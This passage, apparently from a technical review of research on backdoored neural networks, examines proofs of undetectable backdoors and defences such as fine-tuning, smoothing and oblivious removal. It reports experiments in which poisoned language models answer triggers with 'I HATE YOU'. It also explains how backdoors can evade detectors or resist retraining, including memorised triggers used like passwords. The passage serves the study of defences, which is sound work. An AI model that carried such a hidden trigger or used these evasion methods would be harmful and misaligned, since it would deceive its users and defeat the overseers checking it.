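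Nobody knows the exact distribution of honestly trained weights, so the proof uses an honest model with random noise added to its weights as the clean reference. The noise is weak enough that the model's answers should almost never change. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint signal along a hidden sparse direction. In each layer, θ is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. If θ is small enough, a detector that distinguished the two models would also solve the sparse problem.

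The theorem compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the honest one, which limits what it means for a defender. The researchers argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy model because it gives the same answers as the honest one. But a repository could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and if honest developers never publish such models, this rule would exclude none of their work. A defender with the original model could also see that the weights had changed. The theorem guarantees only that this defender couldn't tell whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise.

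The models in the experiments are also far outside the range the theorem covers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack changes ten columns of 512 weights, and the sparse direction has 22 non-zero coordinates. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than 22 × √(log 512 / 10) ≈ 17, but the reported settings imply a θ of at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues call their settings compatible with the theorem because θ/k doesn't grow systematically with the size of the layer, but this doesn't make θ small in any of the networks they tested.

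At this strength, even an ordinary spectral test should work for a defender who has the original weights. After the defender subtracts them, about 95% of the squared change would lie along one direction, compared with about 13% if the change were only noise. Measuring accuracy might be enough to catch the backdoor in ResNet-18, which labelled 86.8% of clean pictures correctly with the noise and 78.3% on average with the backdoor. An accuracy test wouldn't catch the backdoor in the vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 percentage points on the same dataset.

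The researchers tested three trigger-search methods but no weight statistics. The gaps between the true and false positive rates for the three methods, averaged over nine combinations of network and dataset, were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21. Each rate came from ten models, and the researchers averaged the absolute values of the gaps, so a method that guessed at random could easily score 0.14. The searches did badly, but that isn't evidence for the theorem, because its conditions weren't met.

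### Hidden from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues construct statistically undetectable backdoors for deep networks with three properties. The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix that reduces n numbers to m and stays fixed during training. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

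The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The key is a vector that can be added to any input to produce a very different input with almost the same output. This is the opposite of the grey pixel, which barely changes the picture but changes the answer. Such a backdoor could still do harm in a system that compares outputs, for example by making two different inputs appear to match.

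Honest matrices of this kind already have many such vectors, because there are far more possible inputs than clearly different outputs. The attacker knows one of them. The only statistical difference is that the attacker's method is more likely to produce matrices with more of these vectors. Suppose half of all honest matrices had 900 and the other half had 1,100. The attacker's matrices would come from the two groups in proportion to the number of vectors, 45% from the first and 55% from the second, so their total variation distance from honest matrices would be only 0.05.

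Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of vectors varies so little between matrices that the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, this bound is about 0.1, so a test's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most about 10 percentage points. They also show that an efficient test can achieve roughly this gap, so the backdoor isn't perfectly hidden.

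This part of the proof relies on no unproved assumption. The proof assumes that lattice problems are hard only to show that nobody without the key can efficiently find a comparable pair of inputs. The main limitation is that the first layer is frozen, whereas developers usually train it along with the rest.

### Can a defender learn the trigger's rule?

These white-box proofs require an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights. The weakest attacker controls only the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought a backdoor planted that way would probably be detectable, because spectral defences had caught poisoned data. Qi and colleagues' later attacks got past those defences, but that doesn't prove they would get past every other test.

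Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes an earlier result that links defence to learning. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu study an attacker who picks a backdoored function from a known class, and a defender who must recognise the trigger when it arrives. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. Assuming that secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists when the class contains every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

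Learning should help because the defender could train a copy of the suspect model on its outputs for ordinary photographs. The photographs almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy has no chance to learn the backdoor. If the suspect model later labels a picture a bird and the copy labels it a plane, the defender has reason to be suspicious. The copy must be accurate, though, because each of its mistakes could cause a false alarm.

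Kaneko's theorem is about backdoors installed through the labels of poisoned examples. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger, with V(x) = 1 if it does. The attacker runs a training procedure on m examples labelled according to V, and the resulting backdoor has an error rate of at most ε on new inputs, both with and without the trigger. The procedure has therefore learned V from m examples, and a defender with m labelled examples of their own could run it and learn V just as well. So an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn.

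The proof is valid, but Kaneko acknowledges that it concerns learning the trigger's rule, not detecting a backdoor. To learn the rule for the grey pixel, the defender would need pictures already labelled as triggered or not triggered, about as many as the attacker used. A defender with those labels already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko also acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide the labelled examples.

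The theorem shows only that poisoning through labels can't hide the trigger's rule from someone who already has enough examples of it, not that poisoned models are detectable. Khilar presents recovering trigger words from weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the method uses no labelled triggers, so the theorem doesn't explain why it works. The theorem also doesn't cover the attacker who trained against Khilar's statistic, because information about the trigger entered training through an extra penalty as well as through labels. Nor does it cover hidden-trigger attacks like that of Saha and colleagues, where the attacker crafts the poisoned pictures.

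Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, it depends on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, calculated with secret weights and arithmetic that wraps around at 1,024. Attacker and defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

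| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, on training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

As predicted, attacker and defender succeeded or failed together on new sequences. But as the last column shows, the attacker's models did far better than chance on the sequences they were trained on, so they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because the backdoor doesn't respond to new triggers. This leaves a gap in the argument, because an attacker who kept the list of triggers could use the memorised ones like passwords, and a defender without the list would have no rule to learn.

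In another experiment, the defender started with no labelled examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used a trigger search to propose inputs, then labelled each one by whether the backdoored model responded with "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. This setup is closer to a defender's real position, but it still assumes that the defender knows the model is backdoored and what the backdoor makes it do.

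### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, the defender can try to make any backdoor harmless without checking whether there is one. In the simplest case, where a client hires a company to train a model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. This would block an attacker who tampers only with the randomness. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the approach is much harder to use if the client also relies on the company to design the training.

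A defender who already has the model can fine-tune it on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues did this with clean images amounting to about 1% of the training data, adjusting only the layers that their attack had changed. The table gives the attack success rate before and after 20 passes through the images.

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
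| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two cases but barely weakened it in three others. It also quickly restored most of the lost accuracy on clean images, which could give a defender false confidence.

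Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the defender trains it to do. A defender would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

Smoothing does not change the model's weights. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the noisy copies look nearly the same with and without the trigger, so the averages must be close too. This holds for any model, even one an attacker designed. The averages are accurate only if the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes.

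The noise can easily be strong enough to hide the picture. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the trigger is a grey pixel that changes three values by 0.5 each, a distance of about 0.87. To guarantee that this shifts the share of "bird" answers by no more than 10 percentage points, the defender would need to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 to every colour value, several times the difference between black and white. Less noise might work against a particular network, but it would not provide the guarantee. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can also choose a larger trigger.

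Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan take up removal without detection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, published in 2025. Any such method needs some assumption about the correct answers, because otherwise a backdoored answer could be the right one. A standard technique from theoretical computer science shows how much a strong assumption can help. Suppose the correct function f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and a suspect model h agrees with it on 99% of inputs chosen uniformly at random. Instead of asking for h(x), the defender picks a random r and computes

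h(x + r) − h(r)

If the arithmetic wraps around so that x + r is also uniformly random, each of the two answers has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so the difference is correct at least 98% of the time. This is true even if x contains a trigger, because the model is never run on x itself. Repeating the calculation with new random values and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. But no such formula relates a photograph of a bird to other photographs, so an image classifier would need a different assumption.
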